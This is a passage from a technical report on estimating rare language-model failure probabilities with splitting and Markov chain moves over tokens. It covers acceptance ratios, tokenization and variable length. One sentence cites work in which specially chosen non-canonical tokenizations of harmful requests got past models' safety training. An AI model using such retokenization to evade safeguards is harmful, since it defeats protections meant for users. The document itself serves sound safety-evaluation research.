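The effect of this floor depends on how the score is spread over the tokens. Suppose the score is a sum of independent, nearly Gaussian contributions, one per token. Redrawing one token out of k then affects the score like a Gaussian move with b ≈ √(2/k). At a probability level of 10⁻⁹, the acceptance rate is about 16 percent for 10 tokens and 76 percent for 200. In this idealized case, a long prompt allows small steps even though the inputs are discrete. At the other extreme, a failure may require one exact phrase, and replacing any token in that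 phrase then loses most of the score, however long the prompt is. Measurements are needed to determine which case is closer to real models.

### Rules for the best acceptance rate

The acceptance rate of 0.234 that Webb and colleagues aimed for comes from theory about random walks on real-valued inputs. Sun, Dai and Schuurmans (2022) derive a discrete counterpart in *Optimal Scaling for Locally Balanced Proposals in Discrete Spaces*. They study sequences of N independent binary variables, or sites, and define the step size as the number R of sites that a proposal flips. They measure efficiency by the average number of sites that change per step, including steps where the proposal is rejected.

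For a random walk, which chooses sites to flip without regard to how probable the resulting state is, the best acceptance rate is again 0.234. For locally balanced proposals, which favor flips that lead to more probable states, it is 0.574, and any rate between 0.5 and 0.7 is nearly as good. The best number of sites to flip grows like N^(2/3) for locally balanced proposals but stays constant for the random walk as N grows. The random-walk theorem covers only sites whose two values become almost equally likely as N increases, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their extension to other cases is not rigorous.

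So the rule survives in part, but each step must change a whole number of sites. If each site takes its less likely value with probability q, the acceptance rate for flipping one random site is exactly 2q. At q = 0.25 the rate is 50 percent, which leaves room for larger steps. At q = 0.1 it is 20 percent, already below the target, and at q = 0.01 it is 2 percent. Webb and colleagues' rule would then halve the step, but one site is already the smallest possible change. The theorems also assume that every sequence has positive probability, but when sampling is restricted to sequences above a level, many sequences have probability zero.

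### Acceptance ratios for a one-token change

Besides the probabilities of the old and new inputs, Metropolis–Hastings takes into account how likely the algorithm is to propose each from the other. Let x′ be the sequence x with the token x_i at position i replaced by x_i′, and let r(x_i′ | x) be the probability of proposing that token once the algorithm has picked the position. If the tokens are independent, all the unchanged ones cancel, and the acceptance ratio is

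[p_i(x_i′) / p_i(x_i)] × [r(x_i | x′) / r(x_i′ | x)]

where p_i is the base distribution at position i. The algorithm accepts with this probability, or always if the ratio exceeds 1, provided that x′ is above the level.

Proposing from p_i makes the ratio 1, which gives the redrawing move described above. If the algorithm instead proposes every vocabulary item with equal probability, the ratio is p_i(x_i′)/p_i(x_i). When the present token has probability 0.05 and the proposed one 0.00001, the algorithm accepts the change on average once in 5,000 attempts, even if the score would allow it.

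With an autoregressive base distribution, the later tokens no longer cancel. Write x_<t for the tokens before position t. The ratio of the two sequence probabilities is

p(x′)/p(x) = [P(x_i′ | x_<i) / P(x_i | x_<i)] × Π [P(x_t | x′_<t) / P(x_t | x_<t)]

where the product runs over all positions t after i. If the algorithm proposes x_i′ from the model's own next-token distribution, the first factor cancels against the proposal probabilities, but the product remains.

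A single later token can make this product tiny. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is" and 0.0005 after "The capital of Japan is", changing "France" to "Japan" contributes a factor of 1/1,800. Small losses also accumulate. For endings the model writes after the old token, the average logarithm of the product is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of endings after the old token differs from the one after the new token. The divergence is never negative, and it is a sum over positions. If each of 50 later tokens contributes 0.1, the total is 5, and the geometric mean of the product is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 percent.

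The last token has nothing after it, so the algorithm can change it freely, but in a long text the first tokens may hardly ever change. Regenerating the whole ending avoids this problem. Another option is Gibbs sampling, which draws the new token from its exact distribution given the tokens on both sides, so the base distribution never causes a rejection. But this requires the probability of the sequence with every possible replacement token (48,262 in Wu and Hilton's vocabulary), and if the old token is much more likely than the alternatives given the surrounding text, Gibbs sampling will usually draw it again.

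### Two groups of sequences that moves cannot connect

Suppose the only prompts above some level are those whose first two tokens are AB or BA. Changing just one of those two tokens always gives a prompt below the level, so a particle that starts with AB can never become one that starts with BA through one-token moves.

The moves still leave the level's distribution invariant, so with fixed levels the estimate stays unbiased. But they cannot correct the balance if the particles enter the level unevenly divided. Suppose prompts are equally likely to start with AB or BA, and only those starting with AB can go on to fail. If 60 of a run's 100 survivors start with AB, that run's estimate is about 20 percent too high, and if 40 do, about 20 percent too low.

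In the variance formula from the previous section, v_k, which measures how unequal the survivors' prospects are, equals 1 here. If a tenth of the particles reach this level, the level's contribution to N times the relative variance rises from 9 to 19, so disconnection alone does rather little harm. It does serious harm when the group that matters is small, as in the earlier example of a region holding 1 percent of the level. With 100 survivors, 37 percent of runs have no survivor in such a region, and those runs return zero.

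Wu and Hilton mention a more natural case, where the model gives the target token a high logit only if the last two tokens of the prompt are the same. Once a level requires this match, a one-token move cannot replace one repeated token with another, because changing either token would end the match. With uniformly random tokens, the level breaks into 48,262 separate groups. If only one group leads to failure and a tenth of the particles reach the level, the contribution is about 480,000. Direct sampling would need about that many samples to meet both conditions together, so splitting gains nothing at this step.

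The usual remedy is a move that swaps the tokens at two positions, which turns AB into BA directly. If the two positions have the same token distribution, the swap has an acceptance ratio of 1. On a ten-token prompt, choosing the pair of positions at random would propose this swap once in 45 attempts. Redrawing two random positions with uniform tokens would also connect the groups, but it would propose this change only about once in 10¹¹ attempts.

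Chang and Zhou (2024), in *Dimension-free Relaxation Times of Informed MCMC Samplers on Discrete Spaces*, give an example of choosing which of three correlated variables to include in a regression, with at most two allowed. The best choice is variables 1 and 2, but a sampler that adds or removes one variable at a time can get stuck at variables 2 and 3. To leave, it must first drop a variable, and even the better option, dropping variable 2, leads to a model about 10²⁵ times less probable. If swaps are allowed, the sampler can avoid this by exchanging variable 3 for variable 1 in one step.

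With real-valued inputs, a level can also consist of separate regions. A Gaussian step always has some chance of jumping the gap, however small, but a one-token move cannot turn AB into BA. In both settings, particles may be able to cross at lower levels, where the inputs in between are still allowed. The important division of particles between regions is the one at the last level where crossing was practical.

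### Size of the space and mixing time

The variance formula contains only the number of particles, the conditional probabilities and the survivors' unequal prospects. It does not include the number of possible inputs, so a few thousand particles can be enough even though there are 7 × 10⁴⁶ possible ten-token prompts. Similarly, the error of an opinion poll depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the country.

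Splitting depends on the mixing time, which is the number of moves a particle needs to become nearly independent of its start. This number can be unrelated to the size of the space. When no level restricts the prompts, a ten-token prompt becomes independent of its start once the algorithm has redrawn every position at random, which takes about 29 moves on average for any vocabulary size. But if the prompts have two tokens and only AB and BA are above the level, one-token moves never mix, because they can't get from one prompt to the other. Bernard and colleagues estimate that splitting with n particles takes about t n log(n) log(1/p) evaluations of the score, where t is the number of moves per particle at each level. The size of the space can affect the number of evaluations only through t.

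The choice of move can change t enormously. Chang and Zhou consider the subsets of a list of variables. A list of 20 variables has about a million subsets. If the sampler proposes subsets uniformly at random, it needs about a million attempts on average to propose a particular one. If it numbers the subsets and moves only to the next or previous number, it needs at least a million steps to get from the empty set to the full set. If it adds or removes one variable at a time, it can get from any subset to any other in at most 20 steps.

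Chang and Zhou show that, for well-behaved targets in general, the mixing time of a random walk is at most of order M log(1/π_min), where M is the largest number of neighbors of any state and π_min is the smallest probability of any state. For ten uniform tokens, M is 482,610 and the logarithm is about 108, so the product is about 5 × 10⁷. This is large, but far smaller than the number of sequences.

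This bound requires a unimodal target, in which every state except the most probable one has a more probable neighbor. Uniform prompts above a level are all equally probable, so the bound doesn't cover splitting. Chang and Zhou note that when a target has several separate peaks, rapid mixing from every starting point is generally impossible. However, particles in splitting start as copies of survivors, which already form a roughly fair sample of the level, rather than from the worst point. Chang and Zhou prove bounds for such favorable starts that hold even with extra peaks of negligible probability. These starts don't help when a small, disconnected group contains most of the failures, because the initial sample may miss that group altogether.

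### Using gradients to choose the change

If few replacements succeed, an algorithm can try to find them instead of drawing blindly. *Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known method, Gibbs With Gradients. It writes each token as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. A neural network can also process vectors with entries between 0 and 1, which real inputs never have, so its output has a gradient with respect to the entries.

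Let f be the logarithm of the target probability, up to a constant. The method uses one gradient calculation to estimate how much each possible one-token replacement would change f. It then draws a replacement with probability proportional to exp(estimated change / 2) and applies the Metropolis–Hastings test, which keeps the target distribution invariant even when the estimates are poor. A factor larger than one half would favor improvements so strongly that the reverse move would become very unlikely and the test would reject most proposals, while a smaller factor would make less use of the estimates. For ten-token prompts, one gradient calculation replaces 482,610 evaluations of f.

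Grathwohl and colleagues bound how much mixing speed is lost by using gradient estimates instead of exact changes in f. They measure speed by the spectral gap, which is larger for chains that mix faster. If the gradient of f changes by at most L times the distance between two points, the gap is at least exp(−L D²/2) times that of the exact method, where D is the longest step a proposal can take. In their example, a grid of weakly interacting binary variables, this factor is 0.67 regardless of the grid's size. Replacing a token changes two entries of the one-hot vectors, so D² = 2 and the factor is e^(−L). At L = 10 it is below 1 in 20,000, so the guarantee is of little use when the gradient changes quickly between tokens. The guarantee is also only relative to the exact method. One-token moves cannot cross between AB and BA with either method, so both gaps are zero in that case.

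*A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions* (Zhang, Liu and Liu, 2022) introduces a sampler that can change many positions at once. The standard Langevin algorithm moves a real-valued input a little along the gradient and adds Gaussian noise. The paper restricts these proposals to the discrete points. The proposal then splits into an independent choice at each position, so one gradient is enough to update all of them. A single move can go from AB to BA because both tokens can change together. *Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces* (2022) develops similar samplers to overcome the limit of one change per step. *Discrete Hamiltonian-Assisted Metropolis Sampling* (Zhou and Tan, 2025) adds a momentum variable, which gives a method that never rejects a proposal when f is linear.

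Shrinking the step size in Zhang and colleagues' sampler makes it move less often, but doesn't make the moves smaller. Gissler, Saremi and Bach (2026), in *Adjusted Scores for Discrete Langevin Algorithms*, analyze the method on sequences of d binary variables. With a suitable replacement for the gradient, a small step size turns it into damped Gibbs sampling, which occasionally resamples one variable and otherwise leaves the sequence unchanged.

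Gissler and colleagues also prove bounds on convergence, whereas Zhang and colleagues' theorems bound only the long-run error without the Metropolis–Hastings test. The new bounds require interactions weak enough that flipping one variable changes each entry of the guiding vector by at most 1/(2d). For example, let d = 10 and let the long-run error be at most 0.01, measured as the average number of differing variables under the best matching of samples. The step size that guarantees this error reduces the distance to the final distribution by only about one part in 16,000 per step. The guaranteed rate is no better than that of plain Gibbs sampling, although the gradient method was often faster at moderate step sizes in Gissler and colleagues' experiments.

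All these methods depend on how the function behaves between the discrete points, where its values don't affect the target. Zhang and colleagues give a one-variable counterexample, f(θ) = 2ε sin(πθ/2), with θ restricted to −1 and 1. The gradient is zero at both points for every ε, so it gives the sampler no guidance, even though one value is 55 times as probable as the other at ε = 1.

Splitting with uniform prompts has the same difficulty. Above the level, every prompt has the same probability, so f is constant and its natural gradient is zero. Below the level, the probability is zero and f is minus infinity, which violates both Grathwohl and colleagues' smoothness condition and Gissler and colleagues' requirement that every sequence have positive probability. A user can guide the proposals with the gradient of the score instead, and the Metropolis–Hastings test still ensures that the move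 leaves the target distribution invariant. But the bounds no longer apply, and whether the guidance helps depends on how well the gradient predicts the effect of replacing a whole token.

Guided proposals can make mixing worse. Chang and Zhou cite earlier work in which a naive guided sampler was much slower than a random walk because it rejected almost all its proposals. They show that limiting how strongly the sampler favors more probable neighbors fixes this. For unimodal targets whose probabilities fall off fast enough, the mixing time then drops to order log(1/π_min), without the factor M. But their sampler evaluates all the neighbors at each step, so the number of evaluations is again of order M log(1/π_min) unless a gradient replaces the separate evaluations.

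Some gradient-based text samplers do not leave the target distribution invariant, so splitting with them is not guaranteed to be unbiased. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) reports that none of the earlier gradient-based text samplers it examined would draw from the intended distribution even in the long run, and that converting text to a continuous problem added further bias. That paper and *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) construct samplers with the correct long-run distribution. A splitting algorithm that uses a text sampler for its moves therefore needs one with this property, adapted to the current level.

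### Guarantees based on Lipschitz constants

Bernard and colleagues' method for computing a guaranteed interval for a failure probability uses distance more directly than any of these samplers, because it classifies a whole region of inputs from a single evaluation. Its Lipschitz condition can formally hold for tokens, since every score on sequences of fixed length is Lipschitz with respect to the Hamming distance, with L equal to the largest change that any one-token replacement can cause. If a prompt's score exceeds the failure threshold by more than L, every prompt made by replacing one of its tokens also fails.

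The method is nevertheless useless on text. A ten-token prompt and the prompts that differ from it in one token form a group of 482,611, so classifying the whole space in groups of this size would take more than 10⁴¹ evaluations. On continuous inputs, the algorithm can always cut an undecided cube into smaller ones, but on text the next smaller group is a single prompt. Larger groups need a correspondingly larger margin. L is a worst case over all prompts, so a single token replacement with an extreme effect can make L greater than the distance between almost every prompt's score and the threshold. The algorithm would then have to evaluate those prompts one by one.

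## Theory: tokenization and variable length

The moves in the previous section change tokens, but people type text, which a program called a tokenizer converts to tokens before the model runs. Those moves also keep the number of tokens fixed, while real texts vary in length.

### One text, many token sequences

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues describe in *Broken Tokens?* (2025). The vocabulary starts as single bytes. Training repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens in a large body of text and adds the merged token to the vocabulary. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order.

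A tokenizer always splits the same text into the same sequence of tokens, called the text's canonical tokenization. Other sequences of tokens from the vocabulary may spell the same text. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the word "Tokens", which the Llama 2 tokenizer splits into "Tok" and "ens", although "Tok", "en" and "s" also spell it. This word has 52 tokenizations, and the paper's abstract has more than 10²⁶⁷. A program can feed any of a text's tokenizations to a model, but a person who types the text always gets the canonical one.

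*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether a token sequence is canonical: decode it to text, encode the text again and check that the same sequence comes back. With GPT-2's tokenizer, the sequence "th", "x" passes. If a move replaces "x" with "e", the new sequence spells "the", which has its own token, so encoding it again gives one token instead of two. Encoding again can also make a sequence longer, as when "Th", "inging" becomes "T", "hing", "ing".

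### Which probability the algorithm estimates

Suppose the base distribution is over token sequences, and let Z be the probability that a random sequence is canonical. Let p_can be the failure probability among canonical sequences and p_non the failure probability among the others. If a program feeds its token sequences directly to the model, the overall failure probability is

p = Z × p_can + (1 − Z) × p_non

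For example, let Z = 0.99, p_can = 10⁻⁹ and p_non = 10⁻⁶. Then p is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, eleven times p_can, and 91 percent of the failures come from inputs that no typed text can produce. Only 1 percent of the initial particles are non-canonical, so inspecting them would give little warning. Splitting then concentrates the particles on the inputs that fail most often, so most are non-canonical by the last level.

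Random prompts can have a much smaller Z. For pure byte-pair encoding, Vieira and colleagues test whether a sequence is canonical by checking each pair of neighboring tokens. If 90 percent of random pairs pass, roughly 39 percent of ten-token prompts are canonical, but only about 0.003 percent of hundred-token prompts are.

If the program instead decodes each sequence and re-encodes the text with the model's tokenizer, it estimates a third probability, in which each text is weighted by the total probability of all the sequences that spell it. All three probabilities are valid but measure different things, so an estimate is hard to interpret unless its author says which one it refers to.

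### When a symmetric move stops being symmetric

Re-encoding the text can also spoil the moves. For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "a", "b" and "aa", and each prompt has two tokens. The tokenizer merges from the left, so it encodes "aaa" as "aa", "a". A move picks one of the two positions at random and redraws its token uniformly, so each specific one-token change has probability 1/6, as does its reverse.

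Suppose the program converts every new prompt to text and encodes it again before the next move. A move from "a", "b" can replace "b" with "aa", giving "aaa", which the program stores as "aa", "a". This move has probability 1/6, but the reverse move has probability zero because it would have to change both tokens at once. A correct Metropolis–Hastings test would therefore reject the change, but a program that assumes symmetry accepts it. The moves then do not leave the base distribution invariant, and the estimate can be biased even with fixed levels.

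One way to avoid this is to keep the sampled tokens as the particle and re-encode the text only inside the score. The theorems still apply because they allow any function of the particle as a score, and the estimate refers to text that a person could type. This approach also suits models that accept only text. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with a continuous substitute, decoding each point to text with one model's vocabulary and sending the text to another model. However, the base distribution may not be uniform over texts. In the three-item example, "aaa" has probability 2/9 because two sequences spell it, while every other text has probability 1/9.

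Another way is to reject every proposal that fails the decode-and-encode test. This keeps the base distribution, restricted to canonical sequences, invariant and doesn't require Z. But it lowers the acceptance rate, and it may disconnect two canonical sequences if every path of one-token changes between them passes through non-canonical ones.

If the base distribution is a language model's distribution over text, strings are harder to work with than token sequences, because a string's exact probability is a sum over all its tokenizations. Geh and colleagues prove that computing this sum is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a large logic puzzle. Algorithms whose particles are token sequences don't need the sum.

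### Unfinished completions

Tokenization causes less trouble when the completions are random. If failure depends only on the text of an answer, drawing tokens from the model and decoding them samples each answer with its correct total probability across all its tokenizations.

An algorithm that copies unfinished answers should store them as tokens rather than as text. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 gave " one" a probability of 0.98 after the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the". Adding a space to the end of the prompt reduced the probability of "one" to 5 × 10⁻⁷. GPT-2's tokenizer normally attaches a space to the word after it, so the model's input rarely contains a separate space followed by a word.

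Cutting only between tokens avoids most such problems. With pure byte-pair encoding, the beginning of a canonical sequence is also canonical, so decoding it and encoding it again returns the same tokens. Real tokenizers can break this property because they first split the text into chunks by hand-written rules. Vieira and colleagues (2025) note that GPT-2's tokenizer keeps two line breaks as separate tokens when a word follows them, but merges them into one token when the text ends there. If an algorithm cuts the text before that word and encodes it again, the model continues from one line-break token instead of two.

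### How common non-canonical sequences are

For a given text, most of the probability usually lies on the canonical tokenization. Geh and colleagues used three models to estimate the total probability over all tokenizations of strings from a question-answering dataset. The total was never meaningfully higher than the canonical probability. One exception is the string "Hypnopaturist", for which the canonical tokenization had only 0.04 percent of the total and another tokenization had more than 99 percent.

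Vieira and colleagues (2024) found a larger difference on 4,000 bytes of Wikipedia text. They measured 0.66 bits per byte for Llama 3.1 8B when they counted only the canonical tokenization, and 0.53 when they summed over the most probable tokenizations. Over 100 bytes, this difference is a factor of several thousand in probability. They attribute it partly to passages whose most likely tokenization is not canonical. The canonical probability can therefore safely replace the total on some texts but not on others.

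Models sometimes generate non-canonical sequences, and Geh and colleagues found that longer texts were more likely to be non-canonical. Most of the non-canonical texts were not English, and many were code or unusual characters. Conditioning a model on canonical output reduces its error on ordinary text by exactly −log₂ Z bits, where Z is the share of generated texts that are canonical, so this share can be estimated from the reductions that Vieira and colleagues reported on newspaper text in 2025. Those reductions imply that about 35 to 57 percent of complete texts from three Llama models were canonical, and 25 to 44 percent from three GPT-2 models.

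These shares are consistent with the first finding, because one unusual word is enough to make a long text non-canonical. A share of 38 percent, spread evenly over 256 tokens, corresponds to about 0.4 percent per token.

Excluding these sequences one token at a time during generation distorts the distribution. Vieira and colleagues block every token that would make the text non-canonical and rescale the probabilities of the others. This raises a text's probability relative to other texts whenever the blocked tokens were likely. To correct for this, they take the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step, before rescaling, and weight each text by the product of these totals. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z.

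### How much the model's output changes

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks with randomly chosen tokenizations of the same questions. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93 percent of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 88 percent and OLMo 2 7B kept 73 percent. Splitting the questions into single characters lowered these figures to 91, 79 and 62 percent. Models without instruction tuning did much worse, producing largely incoherent text when given questions split into single characters.

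Models that handle random tokenizations well in English don't always do so in other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports that random tokenizations lowered scores by an average of 24 percent for Llama 3.1 8B across 27 languages, 11 percent for Qwen 3 8B and 10 percent for Gemma 3 12B. Scores fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces.

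Changing how a text is tokenized, without changing the text itself, can remove a model's failures as well as cause new ones. Zheng and colleagues raised Llama's accuracy on ten-digit arithmetic from 37 to 70 percent by grouping the digits from the right instead of the left. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, gave a model different tokenizations of the same programming problems and always took the most likely next token. Some tokenizations led to correct programs for problems that the model did not solve from the canonical tokenization even with random sampling.

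None of these experiments measured p_non for a rare failure, and an average loss of 10 percent is weak evidence about the tail. But Ghosh and Jyothi cite earlier work in which specially chosen tokenizations of harmful requests got past models' safety training. So at least some failures occur with a non-canonical tokenization of a text but not with the canonical one. That work does not establish how often randomly chosen tokenizations have this effect, because the researchers searched for ones that did.

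### Rarely trained tokens

Some canonical tokens are also unusual inputs. Developers often build the vocabulary from different text than they use to train the model, so a string can be common enough to get its own token but rarely appear in training. A well-known example from GPT-2's vocabulary is the username of a frequent Reddit poster. Training barely adjusts such a token's embedding, so the model may respond to it erratically.

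A uniform base distribution gives these tokens as much weight as common words. If they make up 1 percent of the vocabulary, about 10 percent of ten-token prompts contain at least one. If erratic responses are more likely to cross the failure threshold, splitting will favor these prompts, and the estimate will largely measure the effect of tokens that users almost never type. The estimate is still correct for its base distribution. Drawing tokens in proportion to their frequency in real text would make such prompts rare, while removing the tokens from the vocabulary would change the probability being estimated.

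### What changes when length varies

With variable length, the base distribution has to give a probability λ_k to each number of tokens k. For independent tokens, the probability of a sequence is

π(x) = λ_k × p(x₁) × … × p(x_k)

There is no uniform distribution over sequences of all lengths, because there are infinitely many such sequences. A language model defines a length distribution, since at each step it assigns some probability to a special token that ends the answer. If the program also cuts off long answers, every answer that would have continued past the maximum length ends up at that length.

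Neither the unbiasedness argument nor the variance formula requires inputs of the same length. The finite sequences over a vocabulary form a countable set, so the exact result of Bréhier and colleagues for step-by-step processes covers completions of any length. Only the bound for every N needs more care. If moves add or delete one token at a time and there is no maximum length, a particle can start arbitrarily far from typical lengths, and no fixed number of moves is enough to remove the influence of every starting point. Setting a maximum length solves this problem.

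The moves are a bigger obstacle because redrawing one token leaves the length k unchanged, so each length forms a separate group that particles cannot leave. As with the disconnected groups in the previous section, the estimate stays unbiased, but its variance is large if failures occur only at lengths that few of the initial particles have.

### Inserting and deleting tokens

Letting particles change length requires a correction to the acceptance ratio. Suppose the algorithm proposes an insertion or a deletion with equal probability. To insert into a sequence of k tokens, it picks one of the k + 1 gaps, including both ends, and draws a new token v with probability r(v). To delete, it picks one of the k tokens.

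The probability of proposing a particular insertion is ½ × 1/(k + 1) × r(v). The longer sequence has k + 1 tokens, so the probability of proposing the deletion that reverses it is ½ × 1/(k + 1). Dividing the second by the first and multiplying by the ratio of the base probabilities gives the acceptance ratio for an insertion:

(λ_{k+1} / λ_k) × p(v) / r(v)

The ratio for the reverse deletion is the inverse of this. If the new token comes from the base distribution, only λ_{k+1}/λ_k remains. The result also holds when v is next to an identical token, because the number of insertions that produce the longer sequence then equals the number of deletions that lead back.

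Suppose each length is 0.9 times as likely as the one before, so the mean length is about 10. If no level restricts the prompts, the algorithm accepts 90 percent of insertions and all deletions except those that would leave no tokens. If the code omits the length factor and accepts everything, all lengths become equally likely, and with a maximum of 100 tokens the mean rises to about 50. If the code instead includes p(v) but omits r(v), with tokens drawn uniformly from Wu and Hilton's vocabulary, the algorithm accepts only about one insertion in 54,000, and nearly all particles shrink to a single token.

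This is the discrete case of reversible-jump sampling, which Peter Green introduced in 1995 for moving between models with different numbers of parameters. With real-valued inputs, the ratio generally also contains a Jacobian determinant, the factor by which the change of variables scales volume. Token sequences are discrete and need no Jacobian, so the correction is simpler for text than for continuous inputs.

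With an autoregressive base distribution, an insertion changes the probability of every later token, as a replacement does. Regenerating the ending avoids this, but it also requires a length factor if the algorithm chooses the cutting point uniformly at random.

If the tokens are independent, the moves can also keep a fixed dimension. Each particle stores the maximum number of tokens and a separate number k, and the model reads only the first k tokens. Redrawing k from the length distribution is then an ordinary move with an acceptance ratio of 1. However, this move can only add or remove tokens at the end, and large changes in k may often produce texts that score below the level.

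### Scores that favor long or short texts

A score that sums a contribution from every token tends to measure length. Dorman and colleagues study completions with very low or very high log-probability, which is a sum of this kind. Suppose that each token independently adds an average of 2 to the negative log-probability, with a standard deviation of 2, and that completion lengths have a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 30. The variance of the total is then 100 × 2² + 30² × 2² = 4,000, and differences in length account for 90 percent of it. Raising the level would mostly select long completions, even if each token in them were ordinary.

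Dividing by the number of tokens creates the opposite problem. With the same numbers, the average has a standard deviation of 1 for a text of 4 tokens and 0.2 for one of 100. Under a normal approximation, a 4-token text has an average above 3 about 16 percent of the time, compared with about 3 × 10⁻⁷ for a 100-token text. An algorithm that searches for a high average would therefore mainly find very short texts. Scores based on the worst token favor long texts again. If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of being a banned word, a text of 10 tokens contains one about 1 percent of the time and a text of 1,000 tokens about 63 percent of the time.

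Sometimes the failure is that a response is too long. Eshra and colleagues use the number of tokens in a response as one of their scores, because very long answers waste computation. This score has ties because it takes only whole numbers, and any limit on response length could create a large tie at the maximum score.

If the score used for splitting favors long texts but the failures are short, the early levels discard most of the particles that could have failed, and the variance rises. Subtracting the expected total for a text's length and dividing by the standard deviation at that length removes most of this effect. Adjusting an intermediate score in this way does not change the failure probability, provided that every failing text still passes all the intermediate levels.

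Dividing by the number of tokens also makes the score depend on the tokenization. Jain and colleagues note that alternative tokenizations usually make a prompt longer, so the same text can have a different average per token. Dividing by the number of bytes instead gives the same denominator for every tokenization of the text. Texts with the same number of tokens can also differ in length. The longest token in GPT-2's vocabulary has 128 characters, so replacing a single token can lengthen the text by up to 127 characters.

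## Discrete problems with known answers: evidence that splitting works without continuity

Researchers have used splitting to count the solutions of combinatorial puzzles since at least 2008. These puzzles have finitely many inputs and mostly whole-number scores with many ties, so neither the inputs nor the scores are continuous. The exact count is known for some puzzles, so researchers can check the estimates directly.

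### Counting as a rare-event problem

Suppose a finite set has a known size, and an unknown number of its members satisfy some condition. That number is the size of the set times p, the probability that a uniformly random member satisfies the condition. When only a small fraction of the members satisfy it, p is a rare-event probability.

Botev and Kroese (2008), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Rare-event Probability Estimation, Combinatorial Optimization, and Counting*, apply splitting to orderings of the numbers 1 to n. An ordering's score is the sum of each number times its position. Only the increasing order reaches the maximum, so for n = 32 the probability of a maximal score is 1/32!, or about 3.8 × 10⁻³⁶. Each move picks two positions and, with probability one half, swaps their numbers, unless the swap would take the score below the current level. Each particle makes n such attempts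 per level.

With 10,000 particles and 20 levels, ten runs gave an average of 3.64 × 10⁻³⁶, about 4 percent too low. The last conditional probability is exactly 1/32 = 0.03125, because 31 orderings score one point below the maximum (those with two consecutive numbers swapped). Botev and Kroese list an estimate of 0.03128. Ten runs are too few to measure the error precisely, and their reported relative error of 5 percent is probably too low, because even ideal moves would give about 12 percent for the average of ten such runs.

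They also counted the orderings of ten numbers that score at least 375 out of a possible 385. Full enumeration gives 2,903, and ten runs with 1,000 particles averaged 2,757, with a reported error of 5 percent, the same as ideal moves would give. But p is about 0.0008, so the event is not very rare. The runs made about 300,000 swap attempts in total, and direct sampling with that many draws would have had an error of about 6 percent.

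### Satisfiability

A satisfiability problem has n variables that are each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A solution is an assignment of values that satisfies every clause. Counting the solutions is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems.

Botev and Kroese (2010), in *Efficient Monte Carlo simulation via the generalized splitting method*, set each variable to true or false by a fair coin flip and use the number of satisfied clauses as the score. Their move goes through the variables in order. For each one, it computes the score with the variable false and with it true. If both scores reach the level, a coin flip picks the value. If only one does, the variable takes the value that gave that score. This is Gibbs sampling, so it needs no step size or rejection rule.

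The main example is a benchmark with 75 variables and 325 clauses, which has 3.8 × 10²² possible assignments. The splitting run used 31 levels, whose conditional probabilities fell from 0.475 at the first to 0.0115 at the last. It took about 2.8 million samples, including a pilot run to choose the levels, and estimated 2,310 solutions with a relative error of 5.8 percent. Ten runs together found 2,258 distinct solutions. A more precise estimator that combines splitting with importance sampling gave 2,258.28 with an error of 0.03 percent, so the exact count is almost certainly 2,258 and the splitting estimate was about 2 percent too high. A random assignment is a solution with probability of about 6 × 10⁻²⁰, so direct sampling would have needed about 5 × 10²¹ samples to match the 5.8 percent error.

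Judging by the reported error, a single pass over the variables was nearly as good as a fresh draw. The algorithm copies each survivor enough times that about 10,000 particles pass every level. With fresh draws, each level would then add (1 − p_k)/10,000 to the relative variance, for a total error of 4.7 percent. The reported error is only slightly larger.

The combined estimator also handled larger instances. On one with 250 variables, it estimated 3.38 × 10¹¹ solutions with an error of 4.4 percent, so the probability that a random assignment is a solution is about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁴. This is weaker evidence for splitting itself, because the estimator also used importance sampling and nobody enumerated the solutions. Botev and Kroese also found that choosing levels during the run made no visible difference on medium-sized problems, but on large ones it caused some bias and made the error look smaller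 than it was.

Reuven Rubinstein developed a closely related method called the Gibbs cloner, where cloning means copying the survivors. A talk on it, *Randomized Algorithms for Rare Events, Combinatorial Optimization and Counting* (2008), turns counting into a rare-event problem in the same way. *How to Generate Uniform Samples on Discrete Sets Using the Splitting Method* (Glynn, Dolgin and colleagues, 2010) compares cloning with ordinary Markov chain sampling, which moves within the solution set and uses no levels. On sets defined by integer constraints, the ordinary method typically missed some points, probably because its moves cannot connect all the solutions. Splitting can reach them by different routes through the lower levels.

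*The Splitting Method for Decision Making* (Rubinstein, Dolgin and Vaisman, 2009) adds capture–recapture, a technique ecologists use to count animals. It takes two samples of solutions and estimates the total from their overlap. With 2,258 solutions, two random samples of 500 would share about 111, giving an estimate of 500 × 500/111 ≈ 2,252. This works only if the solutions are few enough for the samples to overlap.

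Splitting is no longer the leading way to count solutions to logical formulas. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) describes a method based on random hashing that handles formulas with up to a million variables, compared with a few hundred for earlier tools. But this method relies on solvers that work directly on the formula's clauses. Splitting only needs to compute a score, so it can be used when the condition is the output of a large neural network.

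### Fingerprinting codes

Fingerprinting codes are closer to the random-prompt problem. A distributor hides a different sequence of bits, called a codeword, in every copy of a film. If several buyers combine their copies into a pirated one, the distributor extracts the sequence hidden in it and scores each buyer's codeword by how well it matches that sequence. The distributor accuses every buyer whose score is above a threshold, and the rare event is that an innocent buyer's score is above it.

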